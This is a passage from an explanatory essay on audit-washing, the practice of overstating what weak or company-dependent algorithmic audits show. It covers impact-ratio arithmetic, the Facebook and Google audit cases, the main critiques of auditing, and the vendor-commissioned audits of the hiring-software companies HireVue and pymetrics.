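# Audit-washing: do technical audits make contested AI systems look acceptable?

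## What is an algorithmic audit, and what is audit-washing?

Audit-washing is claiming credit for accountability based on an audit that is too weak, too narrow or too dependent on the audited company to support the claim. The term comes from the debate over automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, flags benefit claims as possible fraud or chooses what a social network shows its users. As these systems spread, researchers and civil rights groups called for outside checks, and legislators took up the idea. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly external audit, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. An auditing industry grew to meet the demand. Critics within AI ethics then asked whether some of these audits do harm by making unacceptable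 systems look acceptable. The same question applies to the safety tests that developers of the most capable general-purpose models run before a release.

An algorithmic audit is an examination of a specific AI system against stated criteria by people separate from those who built it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, surveyed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They count examiners as independent if they work apart from the engineering team, even inside the same company. The system should preferably be in real use, and an experiment on a model that researchers trained for the purpose is not an audit. The criteria can range from a loose list of ethical principles to a precise numerical threshold. Birhane and colleagues also require that an audit serve accountability, meaning that it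 must inform a judgement with consequences for the system. The survey excluded many academic papers on fairness because they do not meet this condition.

Practitioners sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff do the work. The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, which the attorney general of Washington DC proposed in 2021, would have required businesses that use algorithms to decide who gets credit, housing or a job to audit their own systems every year and report to the attorney general. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, as Facebook did for the civil rights audit described below. In a third-party audit, outsiders with no contract with the company do the work. The American newsroom ProPublica carried out a famous third-party audit in 2016 of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that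 a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found systematic bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal auditors can see everything and can change a system before anyone uses it, but the public has no way to verify their account. Outside auditors choose their own questions and methods, but they struggle to get data, and the company may retaliate when they publish.

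Writers disagree about what to call different kinds of auditors. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that platforms must hire under the Digital Services Act. Verma and colleagues use "internal" only for an organisation's own audit team and count recognised audit firms as external. Other writers describe the Act's auditors as third parties. The same accounting firm doing the same job can therefore be called internal, external or third-party, and a company can choose the most flattering label. If auditors are classified by contract, the firm is a second-party auditor.

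### The arithmetic of a bias audit

A bias audit compares a system's results across demographic groups. In hiring it starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool sends on to the next stage. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

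impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The men's ratio is 1 by definition. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The tool in the example narrowly passes. If it had advanced 39 women, the women's ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

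The score does not show whether a tool is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts what its makers claim it does, such as who will be a good employee. A program that tossed a fair coin for each applicant would advance about half the men and half the women and score close to 1, but it would have no validity. A tool may also predict job performance fairly well and still score below 0.8.

### From rituals of verification to audit-washing

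Suspicion of audits is older than the AI industry. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as the practice spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He traced this growth to political demands. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, suggests a worry that a check can become a ceremony that reassures everyone regardless of what the auditor examined. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", in which an organisation produces the kind of record an auditor can check, and the auditor checks that record. Bogdanor's review of the book, *In checking, we trust*, reports its bleak conclusion that the spread of auditing was unlikely to bring more transparency or more democracy.

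Goodman and Trehu (2022) extended this concern to AI in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*. Ellen Goodman teaches law at Rutgers, and Julia Trehu worked at the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute that published an edition of the paper as *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. That edition defines the problem as false assurance, in which a firm audits itself or submits to an inadequate audit, then presents itself as compliant with laws and norms when it may not be. Goodman and Trehu describe audit-washing as related to greenwashing and ethics washing, older terms for using cosmetic steps to gain a reputation for sustainability or ethics. They argue that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

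A company engages in audit-washing when it claims more for an audit than the examiners' work supports. It can do this while sincerely believing in the audit. A narrow audit is not audit-washing if the company reports it as narrow.

Goodman and Trehu would require every audit scheme to answer four questions. Who conducts the audit, and with what qualifications, access and independence? What do they examine (the code, the outputs, the staff who can overrule the software), and at which point in the system's life? Why are they doing it, to test compliance with a law or to assure the public that the product works as advertised, and what happens if the system fails? What method and standard do they use?

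The Washington DC bill is clear on some of these questions but not others. Its purpose is exact, because it borrows the established civil rights standard of disparate impact, the legal term for the kind of disadvantage that the four-fifths rule is meant to flag. But it leaves the method entirely to the business. The German Marshall Fund paper accepts that self-auditing might be enough where the legal standard is so clear, but doubts that this would hold for harms that the law understands less well. The Netherlands Court of Audit did better in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government agencies against a framework that anyone can download. Three met the requirements and six failed. But these were state auditors examining state systems, and a private company might not have given them as much access.

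### Facebook's audit and Google's assessment

The German Marshall Fund paper leans on two cases, and neither is a clean specimen of an audit-washed AI system.

In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook (now Meta) commissioned a civil rights audit of itself. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace led the work. In their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, they judged that the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump had set back civil rights, and they called its approach "too reactive and piecemeal". But they had no power to make Facebook act. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to a road map without a vehicle.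 The journalist Casey Newton objected that even full compliance would leave one man in charge of the communications of 1.73 billion people a day.

The Facebook audit is an awkward example of audit-washing. The auditors did not clear Facebook, and Goodman and Trehu themselves grant that they showed the necessary independence, although the company had commissioned them. Facebook did hire a senior civil rights official. Murphy wrote in 2021 that the audit had produced important tangible results, which the company's later crisis had overshadowed, though she was judging her own work. The audit also dealt more with company policy than with algorithms. The case supports the smaller claim that a company can undergo a frank audit, leave most of its decisions unchanged, and still point to having been audited.

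Google's audit report was favourable, but parts of it were withheld from the public. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case over Buzz, a short-lived Google social network. According to the FTC's (2011) summary, the order required a report every two years for twenty years from a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional". Google itself hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to the Benton Institute's *Google tells FTC of progress on privacy*. The firm dated its first report 22 June 2012. A privacy group obtained a copy through a freedom of information request, but it was heavily redacted at the request of a Google lawyer. According to Dark Reading's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions*, the missing passages included those on how Google tested its safeguards and part of the findings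 on whether its controls worked.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, examined what remained. The assessors had checked seven points, among them that Google had a written privacy programme, had employees working on it, and adjusted it when the business changed. They had to find some evidence for each point, and they found a published privacy policy, training for some employees, and a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue came up. They used "attestation", in which the examiner relies on what management asserts. Gray describes the result as circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on that basis. A security expert quoted by Gray, writing about a different certificate, likened the procedure to a high jump over a bar that the jumper had designed. In the assessment for 2016 to 2018,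 which EPIC (2022), the same privacy group, has posted, the criteria were still "seven Google-specific statements", and the assessor still concluded that the controls gave reasonable assurance.

Google was losing in court over the same years. The German Marshall Fund paper quotes Chris Hoofnagle, a law scholar at Berkeley, on several adverse rulings during an assessment period that suggested Google had broken federal wiretapping law. He probably had in mind, among others, *Joffe v. Google* (2013), about the Street View cars that photographed streets and also intercepted data from people's unencrypted Wi-Fi networks. The appeals court rejected the exemption Google had claimed, but it was reviewing only a refusal to dismiss the case, as Advocate Magazine's *Web privacy litigation* explains, so it let the suit proceed without finding Google liable. In August 2012, less than seven weeks after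 the date on the first assessment, the FTC also proposed a $22.5 million settlement over charges that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser (covered in Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga*, 2012).

All seven of the assessors' statements could have been true while Google was intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, because none of them was about what Google did with anyone's data. The harm came from people who took the statements as assurance that Google was handling data properly, and officials encouraged them. Gray quotes David Vladeck, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, promising that auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. In an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, Hoofnagle similarly complains that policymakers mistake these assessments for formal audits, which lets both the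 FTC and the companies tout them. Strictly speaking, they were not audits, since they measured Google against its own goals. For an example involving AI, Goodman and Trehu turn to the hiring-software company HireVue, which advertised a civil rights audit whose scope and independence critics then disputed.

### Three arguments that come apart

Complaints about audit-washing usually mix three arguments. The first, the legitimation argument, is that even an accurate audit can make a system that should not be used look acceptable, because it shifts the question from whether to use the system to how to fix it. For example, asking whether software that infers character from faces treats men and women alike assumes that faces reveal character. Scholars cited in the German Marshall Fund paper make this argument about hiring algorithms, saying that audits lend credibility to the pseudoscience behind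 some of these tools.

The independence argument is that nobody can rely on an auditor to report against a company that chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what the auditor may see. Facebook's auditors did report against the company, but the argument is about incentives and tendencies, so a single report, whether harsh or soft, can neither prove nor refute it.

According to the standards argument, the word "audited" means little while there are no agreed methods, criteria or duties of disclosure. Before audits under the Digital Services Act began, the consultancy Deloitte noted that the Act set out no methodology and that firms and their auditors would have to develop one. Time and legislation can fix a lack of standards, as they did in financial auditing. In mid-nineteenth-century England, financial auditing had no organised profession and no uniform rules. In the United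 States, audited accounts became compulsory for public companies only after the crash of 1929, through the federal securities laws that followed.

It helps to ask which argument explains a given failure. Google picked its own assessor, so the independence argument applies to it. But an assessor nobody could have influenced would have signed much the same letter if given the same seven statements, so the weak criteria explain more of the failure than the fee does. ProPublica had no contract with anyone, so the independence argument does not apply to its audit of COMPAS, but a critic could still ask which of the many measures of fairness it should have used.

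The legitimation argument can hold even when the other two have been answered. Suppose a public agency assigns and pays an auditor to examine a tool that scores job applicants on their facial expressions. The auditor follows an agreed method, publishes everything and finds an impact ratio of 0.95 for women. The tool's scores may still not predict job performance. Testing for validity would catch that, but it would not address other reasons people have to refuse a tool that works. Employers would also have better grounds to trust this audit than one the vendor had paid for, so if nobody should use the tool, this audit would do more to keep it in use than the vendor's would.

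## Can a system pass a bias audit and still be one that should not be used?

The legitimation argument, that even an accurate audit can make an unacceptable system look acceptable, rests on three premises:

1. A bias audit measures differences between groups' results.
2. A system can treat groups equally and still be one that nobody should use, because it does not work, breaks the law or oppresses people.
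3. People take a passed audit as approval of the system.

If the first two premises are true, passing a bias audit does not show that anyone should use the system. The charge that audits make matters worse also depends on the third premise, which is about how buyers, officials and the public react.

### A coin toss sold as a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor claims its tool ranks applicants by aptitude, but the tool selects half of them at random. An employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and 20 people in each group would do the job well. On average, the tool advances 50 men and 50 women, for an impact ratio of 1. On average, 20 of those 100 people would do the job well, the same 20% as among all applicants, so the shortlist the employer paid for is no better than the original pool.

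The ratio of 1 is the expected average, and single batches will vary by chance. With 100 people in each group, the ratio falls below 0.8 in roughly one batch in nine. With 1,000 in each group, that happens less than once in a million batches, so a vendor that pooled data from many customers would almost always pass.

The coin would also pass audits that compare error rates, such as the share of unsuitable people in each group whom the tool wrongly advances. In every group, it wrongly advances half of the unsuitable people and wrongly rejects half of the suitable ones. A perfect tool, however, can fail on the impact ratio. If 24 of the men and 16 of the women would do the job well, and the tool picks exactly those 40 people, the selection rates are 0.24 and 0.16 and the impact ratio is 0.67.

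Some critics think that hiring tools on the market are little better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has called them "elaborate random number generators". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a test of Retorio, a program that assesses job candidates from video. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face, the same performance earned a much higher score. This test of one product does not show that the rest are useless. But Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders audit whether its tool predicts job performance, so there is little good evidence that the tools work.

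Auditors have mostly not checked whether the systems they audit work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, found that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention how the vendor validated the product. They trace this to an unspoken assumption that the systems work, which is common among both critics and promoters of AI.

A bias audit can even miss discrimination. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury point out in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (2022) that employers seldom use one tool alone. Suppose an advertising tool shows a vacancy to so few women that 900 men and 100 women apply, and a résumé screener then advances half of each group. Someone who audited only the screener would calculate an impact ratio of 1 and find nothing wrong, even though 450 men and only 50 women reach the next stage.

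### Equal treatment by a system nobody should use

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) use satire to argue for the second premise. They pose as researchers auditing an algorithm for an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries. The algorithm finds old people with few social ties, and drones collect them for the company to turn into food. The auditors find that the algorithm is biased, selecting 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. After the company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all groups lie between 41.2% and 56.9%.

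The selection rate for white cisgender men stays the same, so the algorithm becomes fairer only by selecting more of everyone else. An auditor could even ask it to select more still, because the share of people who escape in the worst-placed group is only 0.73 of the share in the best-placed group, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. The auditors also improve accountability by giving each victim ten seconds to appeal to the drone, and transparency by having the drone list the variables that led to the decision.

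Near the end, the mock auditors admit that a critic might accuse them of "legitimising" the company's actions "with the stamp of scientific approval", and of treating a moral question as an implementation fault to be fixed with better data. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to language models, with a mulching model that customers can steer towards any set of human values.

The satire proves that a fair system can be monstrous, but it doesn't show which real systems anyone should reject, because everyone already agrees that companies should not eat the elderly. Critics need arguments about particular cases to show that.

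Some systems cannot do what their makers claim. Sloane and colleagues discuss software that judges from a video interview whether a candidate is trustworthy. Its makers assume that facial expressions, pupil size and similar signs reveal a person's inner state. Sloane and colleagues report that such claims have largely failed to show scientific validity, and that they do not support the vendors' further claim that the software can predict job performance. It makes little sense to ask whether the software works as intended if its intended purpose rests on a false theory.

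A starker example from Raji and colleagues is software that Harrisburg University researchers announced in 2020, which would infer "criminality" from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that a face could plausibly be linked to criminality only through bias in the category itself. Raji and colleagues class this task as conceptually impossible. They call much predictive policing practically impossible, because accurate records of when and where crimes occur do not exist. They also think it is easier to argue successfully that a product does not work than to win a dispute about values. If a product works, people have to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, but one that does not work should not be on the market.

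Other systems may work and still be unlawful. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the accuracy and bias of the facial recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police. The software's threshold sets how closely two faces must resemble each other before it reports a match. In ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, the police used a threshold of 0.55. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research group at Cambridge, noted that the laboratory's findings implied the software would have performed worse for Black people than for white people at this setting. The centre welcomed the information about thresholds but objected that the test left out legal and ethical questions. Even if the police choose a threshold at which the racial gap disappears, a court could still rule that scanning the crowd was unlawful.

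The hardest cases are accurate, lawful systems that some people consider oppressive. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be using predictions to jail people before trial for crimes they might commit. Some legal scholars object that this fails to treat defendants as responsible agents. Narayanan does not say whether he agrees, only that the question deserves debate, and comparing Black and white defendants does not help answer it.

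Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, tried to show that such problems affect a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight systems with serious consequences, including COMPAS and HireVue, and checked each for seven flaws. One flaw is that an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision. In their example, a court sets higher bail for a defendant with a high predicted risk, although higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. Another is that developers often predict a convenient substitute for what they care about, as when a medical system predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it. People may also game the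 system, or have no effective way to challenge its decisions.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system, but much of it is partial or circumstantial, including all seven findings for the life insurance tool. They attribute these gaps largely to secrecy and a lack of published research. They also accept that the flaws do not always matter. For example, a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends those people advertisements does little harm when it is wrong.

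Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify predictive optimization before using it, and that critics should not have to prove harm again and again. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they called it "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the version published in 2024, they made the narrower charge that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". They give bias audits a modest role because they regard statistical measures of fairness as diagnostics, which can reveal a symptom of injustice but cannot show that a system is just.

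### Do people take a pass as approval?

The third premise rests more on assertion than on evidence. Narayanan reports that vendors of hiring software use passed bias audits as a selling point, and seem to gain good publicity while avoiding scrutiny of whether the tools work. Sloane and colleagues warned, when New York City's audit requirement was still a bill, that a weak version could give unscrupulous companies "a bureaucratic shield". The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that companies like audits because they can absorb them as a cost of doing business, and that audits are displacing firmer measures, such as outright bans.

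*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes a philosophical version of the argument that does not depend on marketing. It separates legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which concerns how it should exercise that power. It argues that anyone who discusses fairness before settling legitimacy has tacitly endorsed the decision-maker's power. This seems too strong as a general rule. A lawyer who shows that a state executes Black prisoners more often than white ones for the same crime has not endorsed the death penalty, and may be trying to end it.

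Marketing shows only what vendors hope customers will conclude. It also provides little evidence of how audits affect legislators, who might have banned a product if nobody had audited it. Narayanan concedes that the claim that small improvements forestall deeper reform "is hard to test empirically". To test it, a researcher would have to know what an employer or a city would have done without the audit. What institutions have done with systems after an audit is better evidence than advertising, but it still doesn't show what they would have done without one.

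The premise also applies only to audits that a system passes. The AI Now Institute itself says that third-party audits that exposed problems, including ProPublica's, were pivotal in rallying people against harmful systems.

### Auditing more than bias

Defenders of auditing can reply that auditors need not stop at group differences. This is an objection to the first premise, or at least to the step from "bias audit" to "audit". Some of the critics support it. Sloane and colleagues want broader audits, and they propose a form on which an auditor records any hiring tool's name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, what its makers assume, and where those assumptions come from.

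Sloane and colleagues filled in the form for four products, including Humantic, which builds a personality profile from a person's résumé and their LinkedIn and Twitter accounts. Its makers assume that personality predicts job fit, which depends on personality being stable over time. They note that psychologists increasingly dispute that stability. An outsider can also test whether the software meets this assumption. If the same person submits the same résumé in two file formats and receives different personality scores, the software is not measuring a stable trait. The bookshelf in the Retorio video exposed the same kind of weakness.

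Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions about validity for people who are still deciding whether to build a predictive tool. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) recommends that American regulators act against products that cannot work by using general rules on whether AI systems function, without a separate law for each product.

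A broad audit can lead auditors to reject a system rather than ask how to repair it, as an audit of police facial recognition shows. Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, assessed how British police use the technology, and presented the work with Gina Neff at an academic conference the following year. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) compiled legal and ethical standards from existing literature and from comments by academics, officials, campaigners and police organisations, then applied them to three police deployments, all of which failed. According to the University of Cambridge's *UK police fail to meet legal and ethical standards*, the researchers then joined calls for a ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces.

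So the first premise holds for bias audits but not for audits in general. That helps the companies less than it might appear, because the Cambridge researchers worked at a university and chose their own standards. A vendor looking for a certificate has little reason to hire someone who might recommend a ban. The AI Now Institute lists the Cambridge audit among valuable third-party audits, but doubts that broader audits will become normal practice. It argues that broader audits tend to have vague benchmarks, that companies can reduce them to a checklist, and that the work falls on researchers and affected communities with the fewest resources.

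Broader audits are also limited in judging whether a system is oppressive. An auditor can test validity against what happens to the people selected, and legality against statutes and court rulings, which are standards the auditor didn't write. There is no comparable authority on whether a free society should let the police identify everyone in a crowd. A police chief who disagrees with the Cambridge researchers' conclusion can therefore say that they picked the ethical standards themselves.

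### What would take the tool's place?

Another reply rejects the second premise, that nobody should use a flawed system. If an employer abandons a bad tool, a person will make the decision instead, and that person may do worse. Wang and colleagues set out this case before criticising it. Human judgement, the argument goes, is costly, inconsistent and often biased, and people making decisions do not have to state their goals, whereas a developer has to write down what the software predicts. Defenders of algorithms add that a biased program is easier to correct than a biased person.

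Even a tool with no validity can do less harm than the person it replaces. Suppose that a recruiter picks good workers no better than chance, and advances 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.6. If the employer replaces the recruiter with a coin flip, the women's selection rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the quality of the shortlist stays the same. Narayanan opposes these tools but accepts part of this argument. He writes that traditional interviews are not very effective either, so employers may lose little by automating them.

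But an employer who wanted the coin's advantages could hold an open lottery for free, and would not have to tell rejected applicants that a machine had judged them unsuitable. For Narayanan, the main harm of these tools is that they demean people, who must perform for a machine and guess what will earn a high score. He adds that employers use such tools mostly for poorly paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. An audit that compares men with women inside one tool will not detect this difference between occupations. Employers also have options between a lottery and machine learning. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, across a range of tasks, simple formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine-learning models.

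Automation also does not necessarily remove the recruiter's bias, because a model trained on past hiring decisions learns the preferences of the people who made them. Wang and colleagues see some value in the messiness of human decisions, since people can argue about bias as they go, while a program applies one definition of fairness to every case.

Whether a tool should be used depends largely on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues mainly measure systems against their developers' claims, which is a reasonable way to expose false advertising. But a tool can fall short of those claims and still make better decisions than an overworked official. To find out whether it does, someone would have to test both on the same cases. A bias audit of the tool provides only part of that comparison, because it doesn't test the official or measure anything besides bias.

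The comparison with human decision-makers matters less when people object to the decision itself. Those who think it wrong to jail a defendant for a crime he might commit will object just as much when a judge does it on instinct. Likewise, nobody would defend the mulching algorithm on the grounds that people doing the same task had been prejudiced.

### Who should decide whether to use a system?

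The remaining reply is to the third premise. Whether to use a system is a political question, and an auditor who measures bias does not claim to answer it. A fire inspector who approves a casino's sprinklers has not endorsed gambling. If the casino advertised the certificate as an endorsement, the casino would be at fault, and the remedy would be to stop the advertisement and keep the inspections. Voters, legislators and courts should also be the ones to decide whether the police may scan crowds, and they have not given auditing firms that power.

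To answer this question, the AI Now Institute quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who criticize academic research on algorithmic fairness. They think this research keeps people from asking, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?", and draws moral energy away from deeper reform. On this view, a careful disclaimer is not enough, because the audit has already used some of the public's limited attention.

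The history of COMPAS supports both sides, because ProPublica's audit narrowed the argument among specialists and may have widened it among everyone else. After ProPublica published its findings, academics wrote many papers on whether unequal error rates matter and which measure of fairness is right. Narayanan takes this as a sign that people had come to think about such systems mainly in terms of discrimination, although he acknowledges plenty of work on other objections. But Wang and colleagues, including Narayanan, also credit the investigation with giving people a new way to see structural racism in criminal justice.

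A defender of auditing cannot easily combine this reply with the proposal for broader audits. Auditors who judge whether the police should scan crowds at all do claim to answer a political question, but if they leave it to politics, a system can pass even the broadest audit before anyone has answered it. Auditors could avoid this problem by reporting on validity and legality, where they can appeal to standards they did not write, and stating on the certificate that whether to use the system is still undecided. Whether buyers would read that statement is again a question about the third premise.

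## What happened when hiring-software companies commissioned their own audits?

In 2020 two American vendors of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, volunteered for audits. HireVue's software scores applicants on recorded video interviews, while pymetrics has them play short computer games. Both audits were favorable, and both companies said so publicly. Each auditor had a contract with the company it audited, which makes these second-party audits. Enough of the documents are public to compare the companies' claims with what the auditors did.

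### HireVue: one use of one product

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book about the dangers of such software. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020, and its public account, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), came out in December.

The audit covered only the use of HireVue's "pre-built assessments" to hire people early in their careers, including students. The software analysed candidates' webcam answers and their play in psychological games, and scored them on eight competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome the client chooses,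 such as sales or length of employment. It also warned that the case might not be typical of HireVue's business. It had encouraged the company to pick a "challenging" case in order to learn more from it.

ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff, and then a client, an AI fairness researcher and three organisations representing minority or neuro-atypical candidates. Its list of interviewees includes no job applicants. ORCAA asked these people how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It put their concerns in a grid, called an ethical matrix, and reviewed it with HireVue to identify any that could make the product unviable or be a "dealbreaker" for someone. HireVue received a list of tasks for each of these priorities.

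The audit's main finding was that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But ORCAA published no impact ratio for any actual assessment. The only ratio in its report, 0.93, comes from an example showing how the ratio is calculated. The report mostly describes HireVue's procedure, in which the company compares groups' pass rates before and during an assessment's use, and withholds the assessment if the gap is both large and unlikely to be due to chance.

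ORCAA considered validity only as far as it affected fairness. It asked whether the software could predict the scores trained human reviewers would have given, or candidates' psychometric test results, and concluded that it could. If those reviewers are poor at predicting who will do the job well, software that reproduces their scores will be too.

HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech to analyse. An analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, then began to score them by algorithm, which closed the gap in review rates. But HireVue had introduced human review because it was concerned that scoring such answers automatically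 could disadvantage some groups. ORCAA does not report whether the change helped or hurt candidates who gave short answers.

ORCAA lists twenty steps and the status of each. Six began before the audit, HireVue had completed four since then, and ten were in progress or only planned. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about the status of these steps and said it had not checked them.

### What HireVue told the public

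HireVue announced the result in a press release in January 2021, quoting the line about assessments that "work as advertised". It also announced that it had dropped facial analysis. ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun to phase out visual features, such as the way a candidate's face moves, before the audit, but a reader of the announcement could easily assume that the audit had prompted the change. In December 2020, HireVue no longer built these features into new models, but older models kept them until their annual review. People could download ORCAA's report from HireVue's website only after accepting conditions on its use.

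Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, read the report and criticised HireVue's account of it in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). He did not think the report supported the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. He argued that the audit was narrow and had not examined the practices that people had criticised, including facial analysis and predictions of employees' performance.

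ORCAA's own caveats support his point. It left out the custom assessments, which are the ones that may predict performance. It mentions facial features only because they might make candidates uncomfortable or send people with head or face coverings to human review more often, and it does not ask whether facial movements reveal anything about competence. Drawing on the hiring-tool industry, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns more generally that companies may co-opt the results of even a well-executed audit.

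### pymetrics: five questions about the source code

To build a model for an employer, pymetrics asks the employer's high-performing staff to play twelve games. The model learns how their play differs from that of a comparison group and favours applicants who play like the high-performing staff. The company promised not to release any model with an impact ratio below 0.8 for any of the sex and race categories that US regulators use. It checked this on a separate set of players who had volunteered their sex and race.

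Researchers at Northeastern University in Boston tested that promise in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? They found that it did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
2. Do the models use people's sex or race as an input? They did not. The company used this information only to test finished models.
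3. Could an employer get a biased model past the tests by supplying doctored data? The auditors tried, for example by overloading the sample of good employees with white men. Either the software found no model that passed, or it produced one that met the rule.
4. Could the company's own staff release an unfair model, by accident or on purpose? The software would not stop them. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed, and the auditors thought this reasonable.
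5. Could the way the company prepares its data distort the test? When a player's results were incomplete, pymetrics filled each gap with the median, the middle value among all players. Black players tended to have more gaps. Of seven methods that the auditors compared, the median reproduced the real data worst. But when they retested the company's model on data completed by the other methods, it still met the four-fifths rule, up to a cut-off at the 80th percentile of scores.

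The auditors had far more access than an outsider would get. They could read pymetrics' source code, and the company gave them files from seven completed jobs for employers, including the full data for one. They also watched an employee build and release a model. They still had to assume good faith, because pymetrics supplied all the material and drew the random sample of jobs itself.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit", subject to a long list of exclusions. Before starting, they had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. pymetrics was interested in such combinations, but worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations did not require could expose it to legal challenge.

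They also did not assess validity because, as computer scientists, they considered themselves unqualified to judge whether the games measure human abilities or whether those abilities matter in a job. The models did have to reach a minimum accuracy in telling an employer's good performers from other players, but that does not show that the applicants the models select will do the job well.

### What the contract allowed

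Northeastern University's web page *Algorithm Audits* covers the team's work with willing companies. It links to the report, the budget, the contract and an agreement that barred the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, from working for a competitor. Such openness is rare, and it lets readers check each safeguard.

According to Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid $104,465. The money went to the university as a grant, in three instalments that did not depend on the result. The auditors describe the payments as "up-front" in the summary of their report, but under the contract the last third was due up to thirty days after the work ended. The contract also provided for a meeting after the research to discuss the key findings, so pymetrics could have heard them while it still owed money. The auditors state that they had received the full payment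 before they delivered their findings.

The publication terms were strong. pymetrics could see the report thirty days before publication and have trade secrets removed, but could not otherwise edit it or suppress a bad result. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problems and have the fixes described alongside the findings. It had one section removed, on how it trains its models. It could circulate the final report only in full and unedited, which offers some protection against selective quotation.

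Pymetrics knew more about the tests in advance than the auditors suggest. The auditors wrote that the company knew only which part of the product they would examine and that they might use synthetic data. But the contract specified the four-fifths test and allowed the auditors to try training data that was 100% or 90% white men. Knowing this in March, pymetrics could have prepared by the summer, though nobody has shown that it did. Several other tests, including the one on missing data, do not appear in the contract.

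The contract also let pymetrics use the university's name and logo for marketing, in a press release about the project's existence and purpose, regardless of what the auditors found. pymetrics published a post titled "Third-Party Auditing: Why We Invited External Experts into Our Codebase" on 13 May 2020, well before the audit was finished.

### A paper with the company as co-author

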